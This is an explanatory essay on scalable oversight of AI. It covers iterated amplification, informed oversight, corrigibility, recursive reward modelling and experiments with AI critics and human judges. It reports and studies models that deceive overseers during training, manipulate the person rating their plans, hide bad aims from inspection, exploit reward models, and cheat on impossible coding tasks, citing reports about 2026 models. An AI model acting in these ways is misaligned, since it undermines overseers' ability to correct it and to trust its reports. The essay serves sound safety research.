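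Kim and colleagues compared groups of agents with a single agent. On financial analysis, which they describe as decomposable, groups with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, in relative terms. On web browsing, agents that talked to one another scored 9.2% higher. On a planning game where each move constrains the later ones, which they describe as sequential, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. Groups therefore helped most where it was already apparent how to split the task.

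They also found that groups tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could already complete more than about 45% of a task. As models improve, single agents will pass that mark on more tasks, though harder tasks will take their place. The mark is only a tendency, since their statistical model accounts for only about 37% of the variation in performance, but the model did pick the best arrangement in 87% of held-out test cases.

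Their measurements of error fit the arithmetic of long chains. Agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, because a mistake by one of them went straight into the combined result. When a coordinator checked the agents' work first, the groups still amplified errors, but only 4.4 times.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make the comparison stricter by fixing the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a system may use for reasoning. Their questions require several linked facts, always four in one set, so they too are known to be divisible into steps. A single model used all its tokens on one chain of thought. In the multi-model system they studied most closely, a planner model divided the question into steps, other models worked through them in order, and a last one wrote the answer. They also tested four other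 designs, including one that gave independent subtasks to parallel workers and one in which two models criticised each other's answers.

With a budget of 500 tokens, the single model answered 39.0% of questions correctly, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. The planned sequence of steps scored 37.6%, mutual criticism 38.0% and parallel subtasks 34.2%. Tran and Kiela report that at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, the single model was the best system or statistically tied with the best. Planning did better in at least one case, where Gemini 2.5 Pro with 500 tokens answered 66% of one set correctly with a planner and 60% without. But they also found that Gemini's budget control was unreliable. The single model tended to stop well short of its allowance, while a group, which makes several calls, produced more reasoning for the same nominal budget.

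They have a theoretical argument for expecting this. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single model has in view, and M the messages that members of a group pass on. The messages are made from C, so they can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anyone who can answer from the messages M could also answer from C by first writing the same messages, so the lowest achievable error rate with C is no higher than with M. This expresses mathematically the engineer's worry about splitting a design among a hundred people, which is that the next person doesn't have whatever a summary leaves out.

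Iterated amplification only requires several copies of a model to outperform one copy using its ordinary amount of compute, not one given as much compute as all of them together. But if one copy can do as well by thinking for longer, developers have little reason to split the work just to improve ability. Their remaining reason would be easier supervision, because a person can check a small step more easily than a long chain of thought. The tests with language models don't measure this benefit, because they score final answers against known ones and don't require an overseer to find mistakes.

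The theoretical argument also compares ideal readers, whereas real models use long texts imperfectly and may miss a fact in the middle of a million words. Tran and Kiela therefore expect a well-designed group to match, and sometimes outperform, a single model that uses its context poorly. GPT-5 is an extreme example. It scored 0.1 on the pairs in OOLONG even though the whole list fitted into its context, and it needed code and sub-calls to compare the entries.

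## Whether good parts make a good whole

Even if a tree of people or models could reason as well as its supporters hope, its conclusions might not serve the aims of the people in it. In the exchange that MIRI published in 2018, Yudkowsky argued that a group can go wrong in this way even if every member is good.

### Good people running a program they don't understand

Yudkowsky borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and people outside receive fluent replies in Chinese. Searle argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand it even though the person can't. So if the room orders dinner, the person's taste in food has no effect on the order, because the person can't tell which symbols are about food.

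He thinks the same is true of values. If good people each operate one part of a Turing machine and none can see what the whole machine is doing, their goodness doesn't carry over to the machine. Letting them write a different symbol whenever something seems wrong wouldn't help, because no single symbol looks wrong. If the group invents Hessian-free optimization without any member understanding it, no member can tell whether the group is using it for good or evil.

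When Yudkowsky asked what a large amplification tree would look like in practice, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around other people's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and by his account Christiano found the name amusing but perhaps not unfair.

A tree could also become capable by searching for whatever its members approve of. Yudkowsky expected that a search much smarter than the members would find ways to manipulate them.

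Christiano replied that he had never claimed a system of aligned parts must be aligned. He thinks a system acquires bad aims only through specific optimization pressures, meaning that something in it selects actions by a harmful standard. He wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat the process.

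To design the transit system, H might ask some copies what a tunnel would cost and others what could go wrong with it, and then weigh the answers. Or H might have copies write ten thousand proposals and return the one H would like best. The second method may well find better designs, but it also selects for proposals that exploit H's weaknesses.

Christiano conceded that aligned agents can still do unaligned optimization, and that "then we're back to square one". Amplification works only if there is another way to become more capable. He saw this as part of the disagreement about whether people can split up hard thinking, and again wanted to settle it by experiment. His reply replaces a false general claim with a narrower one that could be true. But his list of unsolved problems also included better understanding which kinds of optimization cause trouble, so H doesn't yet have a rule for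 telling a safe search from a dangerous one.

The two had discussed a related question in 2017. Christiano agreed that people would not survive dealing with an arbitrarily powerful system whose workings they couldn't see. But he expected them to build an aligned system with an IQ of 199 before they tried to build one with an IQ of 200, so the overseer would never be far behind the system in training. Another participant guessed Yudkowsky would answer that even the first aligned system, however dumb, would require a learning method powerful enough to produce dangerous optimizers. Christiano replied that the first system would resemble the AI of the time, so anyone who expected it to fail should be able to say what existing systems couldn't do.

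### Checking for X and nothing else

A single component can be hard to check too. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. An automatic test can run the program on many cubes and count its moves, and training can use the result as a reward. A program that also used the computer's memory chips to send mobile-phone signals would pass the test.

Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. It is easy to check that a program does X, but hard to check that it has no hidden features that serve some other purpose, Y. A careless team can train on X at once, without solving the new problems that a careful team has to solve first. In Christiano's slightly different account of the cause, training selects the agent only for doing X but may produce one that pursues Y, and such an agent chooses actions that serve both.

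Exact imitation of a person would avoid the problem, because the model's outputs would have only the properties of the person's outputs. If the person is good, the model's outputs would have no hidden Y. Yudkowsky considered this the most interesting idea in Christiano's approach and said it was why he still found Christiano's work exciting.

However, Yudkowsky thought exact imitation would require a more capable system than the one the developers wanted. Building a Go program that beats Shusaku, a great player of the past, is easier than building one whose games a scholar can't tell from his. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, a system that imitates a person exactly needs all of that person's abilities in addition to its own. Yudkowsky concluded that it would have to be a superintelligence, so developers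 would need to control a superintelligence before they could take the first step.

A less exact imitation might need less ability, but its safety depends on how it differs from the person. Yudkowsky would trust a model that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, but he wouldn't trust a model merely because people couldn't tell it from a human, since it might do any amount of harm that people can't detect.

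He also examined an earlier scheme of Christiano's, in which developers would train a million different predictors of human behaviour, hoping that at least one simply predicted faithfully. Where the predictors disagreed, a real person would supply the answer, and the developers would discard any predictors that had done badly.

Yudkowsky estimated how much testing this would take. Suppose a tree sends a quadrillion messages, and a harmful replacement for any of a billion of them could corrupt the result. If a dishonest predictor replaces each of those billion with a probability of one in a million, about a thousand harmful messages get through. Yet its predictions of honest messages are almost perfect. Each comparison with a real person multiplies the odds in its favour, relative to a faithful predictor, by only 0.999999. To reduce them to about one in a thousand takes seven million comparisons:

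0.999999^7,000,000 ≈ 0.001

If each comparison takes a day of a person's thinking, that is about 19,000 years of work, and Yudkowsky thought the true number might be higher. Christiano expected better mathematics to reduce this to a few comparisons for each bad predictor. But he had become pessimistic about the scheme for other reasons. He agreed that a method that made AI a million times slower would be useless, and he thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed".

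Christiano also agreed that exact imitation wasn't realistic, but said his approach didn't depend on it. He hoped to use informed oversight and reliability instead. In informed oversight, a smarter overseer understands enough of a weaker model's thinking to recognise an action with a hidden harmful purpose. Reliability means ensuring the model never does something disastrous, even in situations that rarely or never occur in training. Christiano said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

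### Knowing what the model knows

An overseer can be smarter than a model and still fail to supervise it. Arbital's *Informed oversight* illustrates this problem with a strong agent, B, that rewards a weaker agent, A. A produces an action y and receives the reward B(y), but B cares about the action's true value, U(y). Rewarding A this way works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A can't predict how B's estimate will be wrong. If A can predict that B overrates designs with detailed ridership forecasts, it can get more reward by adding detail than by improving the design.

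Greater intelligence doesn't prevent this, because A may know something about its own action that B doesn't. Christiano gives the example of an agent defending a computer network. The overseer can see every bit the agent sends, but a harmless-looking sequence can do a great deal of damage, so the overseer has to know what the agent knows about those bits. One of his suggestions is to have the agent share its internal parameters with a second model that learns to explain its actions.

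He developed ascription universality to state what the overseer needs. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he compares two sets of estimates, 𝔼¹ and 𝔼², from the point of view of an observer with estimates 𝔼. 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

For example, suppose an overseer predicts 40,000 passengers a day on a new line, while the supervised model predicts 60,000. If the overseer dominates the model, an observer who sees both predictions should still expect about 40,000. If the observer instead expects 45,000 because of the model's prediction, that prediction apparently reflects something the overseer has missed.

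A family of overseers is ascription universal if, for any computation C, the matching overseer dominates every belief that someone could reasonably ascribe to C. The overseer may be somewhat more powerful than C, and in practice it may also look inside C. If C designs a computer with a backdoor that will work, the overseer should know about the backdoor. The overseer's approval would then be a safe reward for a model, since an observer would have no reason to trust the model's assessment of an action over the overseer's.

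C could still trick the overseer under this definition, which requires only that the observer has no reason to expect it. The definition also depends on who the observer is. A debate judged by Alice isn't universal from Christiano's point of view unless he thinks Alice knows everything he knows. One reader pointed out that the overseer would have to know a random number the observer had just thought of. Christiano accepted that the definition needed work.

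Christiano also considered which computations would be hard to dominate. Suppose training tries many programs and keeps one that predicts past answers well. If the program works by deduction, from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", HCH can follow the steps, see that the rules explain the data and learn to trust them. If the program instead simulates the room Alice and Bob are in, atom by atom, the simulation may imply many facts about them, but HCH sees only atoms and has to search for a way to translate between atoms and people. Christiano hopes that this search is not much harder than finding the program.

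Christiano was most worried about programs that work well for reasons nobody can explain. Their success is evidence that their conclusions are true, so HCH can't ignore them, but it may be unable to extract those conclusions. He doubted that any of the practical versions he described, including HCH with tools for inspecting a model, would be universal without additional mechanisms. So he still had no method that he expected to achieve informed oversight, which he had defined only provisionally.

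### Preserving a willingness to accept correction

Christiano hopes to preserve corrigibility throughout the sequence of models, but doesn't expect each model to hold a complete and exact set of human values. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he defines a corrigible system broadly, as one that helps its overseers find out whether they built it correctly, fix any mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control.

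Christiano argues that corrigibility is easier to preserve because small errors tend to correct themselves. A system with slightly wrong values will normally build successors that share those values, so the error persists or grows. But a corrigible system that knows the overseer's preferences only roughly will still try to build successors that have the overseer's actual preferences, because it can predict that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. In amplification, a growing group might drift away from the overseer's values, but as long as it stayed corrigible, it would try to notice and correct the drift.

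This depends on why the system accepts correction. If it does so only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in those values could make the two adversaries. Christiano has in mind a system that follows the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it switch off when told to. He thinks a model can predict that preference, or that people don't want it to lie to them, without a detailed theory of human values.

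Yudkowsky argued that people shouldn't rely on corrigibility unless they can state it simply enough to check it themselves. A system that seems corrigible while it is less intelligent than people might behave very differently when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how a system reasons rather than be one more principle for it to reconsider. He put the chance of finding a clean definition at about 50%. He also granted that if a model has to learn corrigible reasoning, what it learns can fail in unfamiliar situations, and that corrigibility doesn't protect against this failure.

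The 2026 post *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* dismisses iterated amplification as too weak to matter, but defends its aim of building a system that does only what its overseers would approve of. A system that acts to receive approval later has a reason to brainwash the overseer, whereas one that judges each plan by what the overseer would think of it now would give a plan to brainwash the overseer a low score.

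The post gives a human example, in which Alex admires Hugh, a man who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest, and would enjoy the praise. But when he considers doing it, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so the plan feels wrong to him before anyone finds out. The example shows that people can be motivated by how they imagine someone they admire would react, though the post acknowledges that other motives are sometimes stronger.

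The post doesn't explain how to build such a system. An AI system would have to evaluate far more plans than a real person could judge, so it would need a learned substitute for the overseer, and that substitute might be wrong. It might also be unable to judge a plan that uses concepts the overseer has never encountered. Amplification was supposed to solve both problems, and the post offers no other solution.

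Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI system's only goal, told 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin that his proposal had led to essentially no empirical work, not even a benchmark.

### Stuart Armstrong's criticism

Stuart Armstrong, another critic of iterated amplification, thinks "preserving alignment" isn't a well-defined aim. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends messages to whom, but the same filter might not be aligned if it had more power. Armstrong accepts that some procedure could keep each new model safe on the previous model's tasks, with the same policies to choose from. But the new model will have harder tasks and more policies available, and its predecessor's good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will use them.

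The problem remains even when tasks are small, because whether an action is acceptable can depend on facts far outside the task. A model driving someone to an important meeting may have to decide whether to run over a pigeon, and the right choice depends on whether the bird is a common city pigeon or the last male of its species. Giving every copy the full context would undo the division into small pieces, and Armstrong thinks giving them a complete list of the trade-offs is as hard as solving alignment itself.

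He is also concerned about H, the person at the top. In late rounds, H can't decide anything important without summaries and forecasts from copies of the model. The way the copies phrase a summary could steer H, even if every sentence is true. A bias they all share would have this effect without any coordination. Armstrong adds that people's preferences are partly undefined and partly contradictory, so almost any summary will influence what H ends up wanting.

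He also describes how a manipulative model could develop without anyone intending it. Suppose H runs several copies on a problem and stops as soon as one produces a plan that H likes. Distillation then trains the next model to produce acceptable plans quickly. After a few more rounds, the model may be very good at getting H to approve its plans. If H looks for signs of corruption, the process favours models that appear uncorrupted, and a corrupt model might be better at appearing so than an honest one. H's ordinary working habits could therefore introduce the harmful optimization that Christiano wants to exclude.

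The overseer, H, can also cause the trouble. If H distrusts the people supervising later rounds, H might use the model to influence their decisions, perhaps for good reasons. Distillation would then train the next model to do the same.

One reader replied that Armstrong had overlooked corrigibility, which gives each round a more definite target than "alignment". Every copy should try to help the user and keep the user in control, and H would have to do the same. The reader admitted that learning corrigibility might be as difficult and as sensitive to error as learning values. Armstrong doubted that corrigibility could deal with contradictory preferences. It answers part of his criticism, because a copy can ask about the pigeon instead of guessing, but it gives a copy no method for summarising a report without influencing the person who reads it.

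Armstrong thought his own examples were easy to fix, but he objected to fixing problems one at a time until nobody could think of another. He wanted a principled reason to believe that few remained. He was more sympathetic to a modest version, in which people would use a few rounds of amplification to help with alignment work and then stop.

### When the distilled model has other aims

Armstrong thought distillation might add small errors but had no real objection to it. Distillation also carries a risk even if the group gives perfect answers. Training compares the model's answers with the group's, so two models that give the same answers to every training question get the same score, even if one has different aims and would act on them in other circumstances. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the result as unacceptable behaviour on some input after deployment,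 despite good performance in training.

Hubinger analysed this risk for several methods in 2020. He separates outer alignment (whether the training objective is good) from inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues that objective). For iterated amplification with imitation, outer alignment depends on whether HCH is aligned. He thinks it might be, as long as people, rather than persuasive messages, control what happens in the tree. Inner alignment could fail even if HCH is aligned. The worst case is a deceptive model, which pursues a different objective and behaves well in training to hide this.

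Hubinger's first safeguard is to have the group inspect the model at intervals, using tools that examine its internal workings and inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. If it does this whenever the training target changes, the inspecting group is always at least as strong as the group the model has been learning to imitate. But the model can become stronger than that group by finding a more efficient way to do the same work, and it must do so for the method to compete with ordinary training. Even a weaker model might succeed in hiding, since concealment may be easier than detection.

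The second safeguard, relaxed adversarial training, makes the inspection part of training. The model learns both to imitate the group and to lower the group's estimate of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. This could steer the model away from deception before it starts. But it also rewards the model for looking safe, so training may produce a model whose internal workings are too obscure for the inspectors to find the problem.

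The inspectors might find it easier to check for a simpler property that would rule out deception. Hubinger suggests myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and ignores the answer's consequences. A model that did consider consequences might give H simpler and less useful answers to make H easier to imitate in the next round.

A variant of amplification rewards the model for answers that the group approves of, instead of training it to copy the group. Approval may be a better training signal, since people often recognise good ideas that they couldn't have produced. But repeated training then leads towards a tree in which people alternate with models trained for approval, rather than towards HCH. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree is aligned. Rewarding approval also gives the model a direct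 incentive to fool H.

Christiano's second substitute, reliability, addresses the same risk. One approach is adversarial training, in which people or models search for inputs that make the model fail and then train it on them. He explains its limits with an example in which the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A search lasting a year would find 24 failures, and a search a thousand times longer would find only ten more. In use, the model will encounter far more situations than any search can cover.

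In an early experiment with the method, De Haas, Shlegeris, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to reject a model's story continuations if someone gets injured in them. They used several techniques to find examples the classifier missed, including a tool that helped people write them, and trained it on those examples. An ordinary reader can recognise an injury in a story, so the experiment didn't test whether an overseer can recognise a failure that only the model understands.

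Christiano also hoped to use mathematical proofs that a model never fails badly, and tools for inspecting its reasoning. Such proofs require an exact definition of failure, which nobody has. To show why inspection could help, he imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans always comply, but only because they expect to die otherwise, and they would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape. Testing their behaviour wouldn't reveal this, but inspecting their thoughts might. He thinks such inspection would be possible in principle, because a model can pursue a harmful aim intelligently only by using abilities that it also uses during training. If inspection reveals a bad aim, he advises against simply training it away and continuing, because many rounds of that could remove only the bad aims that the inspectors can understand.

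Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their 2026 models cheated on impossible coding tasks. This behaviour fits Yudkowsky's problem of "X and nothing else" better than it fits Hubinger's worst case, because a model can fake success without having a hidden long-term aim. As far as is publicly known, neither company trained its model by iterated amplification, so these results don't show how often a distilled model would fail to share the aims of the group it learned from.

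## Recursive reward modelling and AI-assisted evaluation

Leike and colleagues designed recursive reward modelling so that agents trained on easier tasks help a person rate the work of more capable agents. Each agent learns to earn high ratings instead of copying a group's answers, so there is a risk from the start that it will learn to fool the person. Hubinger saw the same risk in rewarding approval.

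The person first trains an agent, A₁, on a task simple enough to rate without help. After that, each agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the person rate the work of the next agent, Aₖ. It might summarise a large amount of data, solve part of the problem, or inspect the inner workings of Aₖ. The agents do a larger share of the evaluation in each round.

### From summaries to a novel

Leike and colleagues' example of a novel-writing agent shows how two levels fit together. Rating a novel properly means reading all of it, which is slow and expensive. A helper could summarise the plot, check the grammar, follow the characters' development and assess the prose. Each task covers one aspect of the book and requires much less writing than a novel does.

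In the first round of the plot summary example, A₁ writes two summaries of the same story and the person picks the better one. A₁ learns from these choices through a reward model. In the second round, A₂ writes two novels and A₁ summarises both. The person reads the summaries, looks up any passage that seems odd, and picks the better novel. These choices train the reward model for A₂.

In the first round, however, a person can't tell whether A₁'s summary of a novel is accurate without reading the novel. They could train A₁ on short stories and hope the skill carries over to novels, or they could add a level below, where an even narrower agent summarises single chapters.

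Leike and colleagues compare the levels to statements in logic. Ordinary reward modelling corresponds to ∃x φ(x), meaning that there is some behaviour x that the person, φ, approves of. With a helper, this becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

If y stands for an objection, the task is to find a novel that the person still approves of no matter which objection the helper raises. Each further level adds a quantifier (∃ or ∀). Since mathematicians can write almost any formal statement they care about in this way, Leike and colleagues think the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. The comparison assumes that each agent finds the best x or y and that the person judges φ correctly.

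### Where the two assumptions fail

The first assumption is that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. This probably doesn't hold for yes-or-no questions answered without an explanation, or for releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. Leike and colleagues list the gene release among the tasks that people can't evaluate directly because the effects are delayed. An agent might choose a gene in an afternoon, but it might take decades to find out whether the choice was good. Asking for an explanation helps less here than with a yes-or-no question, because some of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

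The second assumption is that each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to judge. Otherwise, the person would already need an agent about as capable as the one they are trying to train. Checking a novel's grammar meets this condition. Judging whether resentment between two characters builds effectively may not, if it builds through details that are each too small for a chapter summary. The helper must then follow the whole novel, and may need to understand it nearly as well as its author. Another of the 2018 examples, an agent that writes research papers, raises the same doubt. Leike and colleagues point out that peer reviewers routinely assess such papers, but a reviewer has to know the field to judge whether a result is new.

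### Earning a reward instead of copying

Leike and colleagues regard their method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. The difference is clearest if training is perfect. H(x | A) denotes the rating that the person, H, gives x with help from A.

- With imitation, Aₖ gives the answer that H would give with help from Aₖ₋₁.
- With reward modelling, Aₖ gives the x for which H(x | Aₖ₋₁) is highest.

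Repeating the first rule leads to HCH, and repeating the second leads to Hubinger's tree, in which people alternate with models trained for approval. The final answer in Hubinger's tree comes from a search for the answer the person rates most highly, and each helper's advice comes from another such search.

Leike and colleagues imagine an expert estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. The expert asks for the population, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long people store them. With six million people each eating two pineapples a year and storing them for two weeks, the answer is about 460,000. A model trained by imitation learns to give the answer this reasoning leads to, whereas a model trained on ratings only has to give an answer the expert rates highly. The second model might use import records in a way the expert hadn't thought of, or invent a figure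 and support it with impressive sources.

The freedom to search could therefore make the model better than the group that supervises it, but it also lets the model exploit the group's errors. Suppose A₁ makes incoherent plots sound coherent when it summarises them. If A₂ imitated human authors, this flaw wouldn't affect what it wrote. But if A₂ is trained on ratings based on the summaries, it can earn the same reward for an incoherent plot as for a coherent one. Leike and colleagues note that it is hard to rule out such loopholes without also ruling out brilliant solutions, such as a move by AlphaGo that no human would have recommended.

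"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" reprints a result from an Atari experiment in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward the model gave the agent kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed. The paper suggests that a person should keep giving ratings during training, so that the reward model can learn from the agent's new ways of exploiting it. In recursive reward modelling, the AI helpers that assist with evaluation would presumably have to adapt to these exploits too.

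Leike and colleagues expect that imitating an expert's reasoning would produce agents easier to understand and trust, but that this approach might not be economically competitive. In their own method, a person has to rate the agent's result and may also rate its reasoning.

### Tests from 2021 to 2024

The main early tests are dated because they used much weaker models than today's. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although the model could read only about 1,500 words at once. A fixed rule cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. If each summary is an eighth as long as its source, a book of 100,000 words shrinks to 12,500 words, then to about 1,560, and then to about 195.

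Raters saw only the text the model had received, which at the higher levels was its own earlier summaries. If raters had needed to read the books, each data point would have cost more than 50 times as much. The study also supports the first assumption for this task, because people could compare two summaries of a passage in about a third of the time they needed to write one. A smaller model also performed better when trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons than on 20,000 written summaries.

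For the final test, people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, as did some human summaries, but on average the model did significantly worse than people. Summaries of whole books scored lower than those at any single step because mistakes accumulated from one step to the next. Training on the full tree of tasks was no better than training on only the first dozen or so tasks in each book.

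In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand to dance. The model was given only that passage and mistakenly reported a marriage proposal. A rater at the next level who saw only this summary would have no reason to object. A reader can use the tree of summaries to trace an individual claim back to the original passage, but must first have a reason to doubt it.

An assistant that points out flaws might help human evaluators notice them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to imitate critiques that people had written. For instance, one summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom is in a video game. To test the model, people wrote summaries with hidden flaws. Other readers found the intended flaw 27% of the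 time without help and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The people who wrote the flawed summaries judged 71% of the readers' criticisms valid when the readers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the readers don't seem to have accepted more bad criticisms.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model could tell that an answer was flawed and, separately, whether it could describe the flaw. Their results suggest that even large models detected flaws they didn't describe, and they found no clear evidence that this gap narrowed as models grew. The gap is a small, measurable example of Christiano's concern about informed oversight, that an overseer may not get all the information the model has.

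*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adapts sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, to study AI-assisted evaluation before models surpass experts. Sandwiching uses tasks on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check the results only at the end.

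In a simplified trial, participants used a chat assistant to answer specialised exam questions, or to answer questions about a 5,000-word story within five minutes. Alone, they answered 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions correctly. With the assistant, they reached 75% and 77%. The assistant alone scored at most 66% and 67%. Participants learned to ask it for quotations from the story, and to restart the conversation to check whether its answers were consistent.

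These figures leave out one of the five participants on each task. Bowman and colleagues removed these two people because they scored 84% and 89% unaided, too high to count as non-experts. The others saw the right answer after every question, which a real overseer couldn't. Nobody trained the model on the participants' answers, so it had no chance to learn to exploit their mistakes. The participants' combined vote also reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct.

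*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) describes a critic model trained with RLHF to find errors in code. When the code contained naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. It sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these and found about as many real bugs as it did alone.

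### Critiques of critiques

Since a critique can be wrong too, someone has to judge it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging becomes easier with each additional level of critique. The participants were 32 graduates, who worked on multiple-choice exam questions. For a critique, a participant read two people's answers, with their reasoning, and then chose an answer. For a critique of critiques, another participant read two critiques as well as the original answers. In mathematics, accuracy was 66% for people answering alone, 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% with one more level.

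People at the later levels had more to work with because they could see everything written before. Wen, Lou and colleagues therefore compared their results with majority votes that took a similar amount of effort. They counted one critique of critiques as equal in effort to five answers, since it builds on two answers and two critiques. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Exam | One person alone | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
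|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

With equal effort, critiques of critiques beat a vote among critiques by four percentage points in mathematics and by less than three elsewhere. Each exam had only 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points. But judging critiques was often quicker than judging answers. On the Chinese exam, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 10.3 minutes for a critique of critiques.

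Next, the same participants judged answers and critiques written by two Qwen2.5 models. The questions were harder this time, and the models did better on them than the participants did alone.

| Task and model | Person alone | Model alone | Person judges answers | Person judges critiques | Person judges critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
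| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Seeing the answers helped people a lot, but with the larger model in English they scored less than two points above the model itself. The further levels had no consistent effect, and the last one lowered accuracy in three of the four rows. So critiques of critiques seem easier to judge than answers when people write the critiques, but the evidence is much weaker when a model writes them.

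When models filled every role, extra levels mostly brought little or no improvement. On questions that the models often got wrong, if both answers a model read were wrong, Qwen2.5 14B recovered the right answer only 1.1% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 13.6% of the time. Both are small models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The critique writers in these experiments were not trained to win the final judge's approval, and such training would give a model a reason to mislead.

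### Helping judges of a system that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes from two studies of people judging with AI assistance that a judge who knows an AI system is usually right may be hard to help. Part of the difficulty is that accepting every answer already leads to few mistakes. If 90 of a system's 100 answers are right, a judge who accepts them all makes 10 mistakes. Advice that helps the judge catch five of the wrong answers but also leads them to reject six right ones raises the total to 11.

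*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) proposes dividing the rating work between a model and people. In its fact-checking test, the model did better than human raters on claims where it was confident, and the raters did better on the rest. Developers could therefore keep the model's confident verdicts and send the other claims to people. This requires the model's confidence to be a reliable guide to its accuracy, as it was in the test. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that RLHF can make that confidence less reliable. The share of claims on which people do better may also shrink if models improve faster than raters.

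### Training better critics

One way to train a critic with verifiable rewards is to have it comment on another model's answer, let that model revise the answer, and reward the critic if the revision is correct. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that this reward alone doesn't produce good critics, because it creates a conflict between learning to tell right answers from wrong ones and learning to give useful advice. The paper proposes training in two stages to develop both skills.

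Rewarding only the final verdict is also a problem for reward models that write a critique before choosing between two answers. Such a model can choose correctly half the time by guessing, so a correct choice is weak evidence of good reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds a reward for making the same main points as a human critic. It measures the overlap with the F1 score:

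F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P is the share of the model's points that match the human's, and R is the share of the human's points that the model found. If the human made four points, the model made five, and three match, then P is 0.6, R is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67. In tests with two small models, this extra reward consistently gave better results than rewarding only the verdict.

*EnGRICH* (2026) applies the idea to data for which people gave verdicts but no critiques. A model called the MetaCritic learns criteria from human critiques in other data and uses them to score the critiques a reward model writes during training. The resulting reward models did better on seven tests and were more useful for training other models. This resembles the 2018 scheme because a model trained on human judgment helps supervise another model. But the MetaCritic's criteria come from critiques people wrote, so the experiments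 don't test the method on work beyond human judgment.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of ways to make AI agents reliable, says it is too early to rank recursive reward modelling against debate or process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The evidence for process reward models comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where people or programs can often check a single step. An agent planning a transit line may take few steps that anyone can check on their own.

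## How debate works and what it could prove

In recursive reward modelling, someone has to train the helper that points out flaws and then judge whether its criticism is fair. In debate, the critic is an opponent that is rewarded for winning, and the first model can respond to its criticism.

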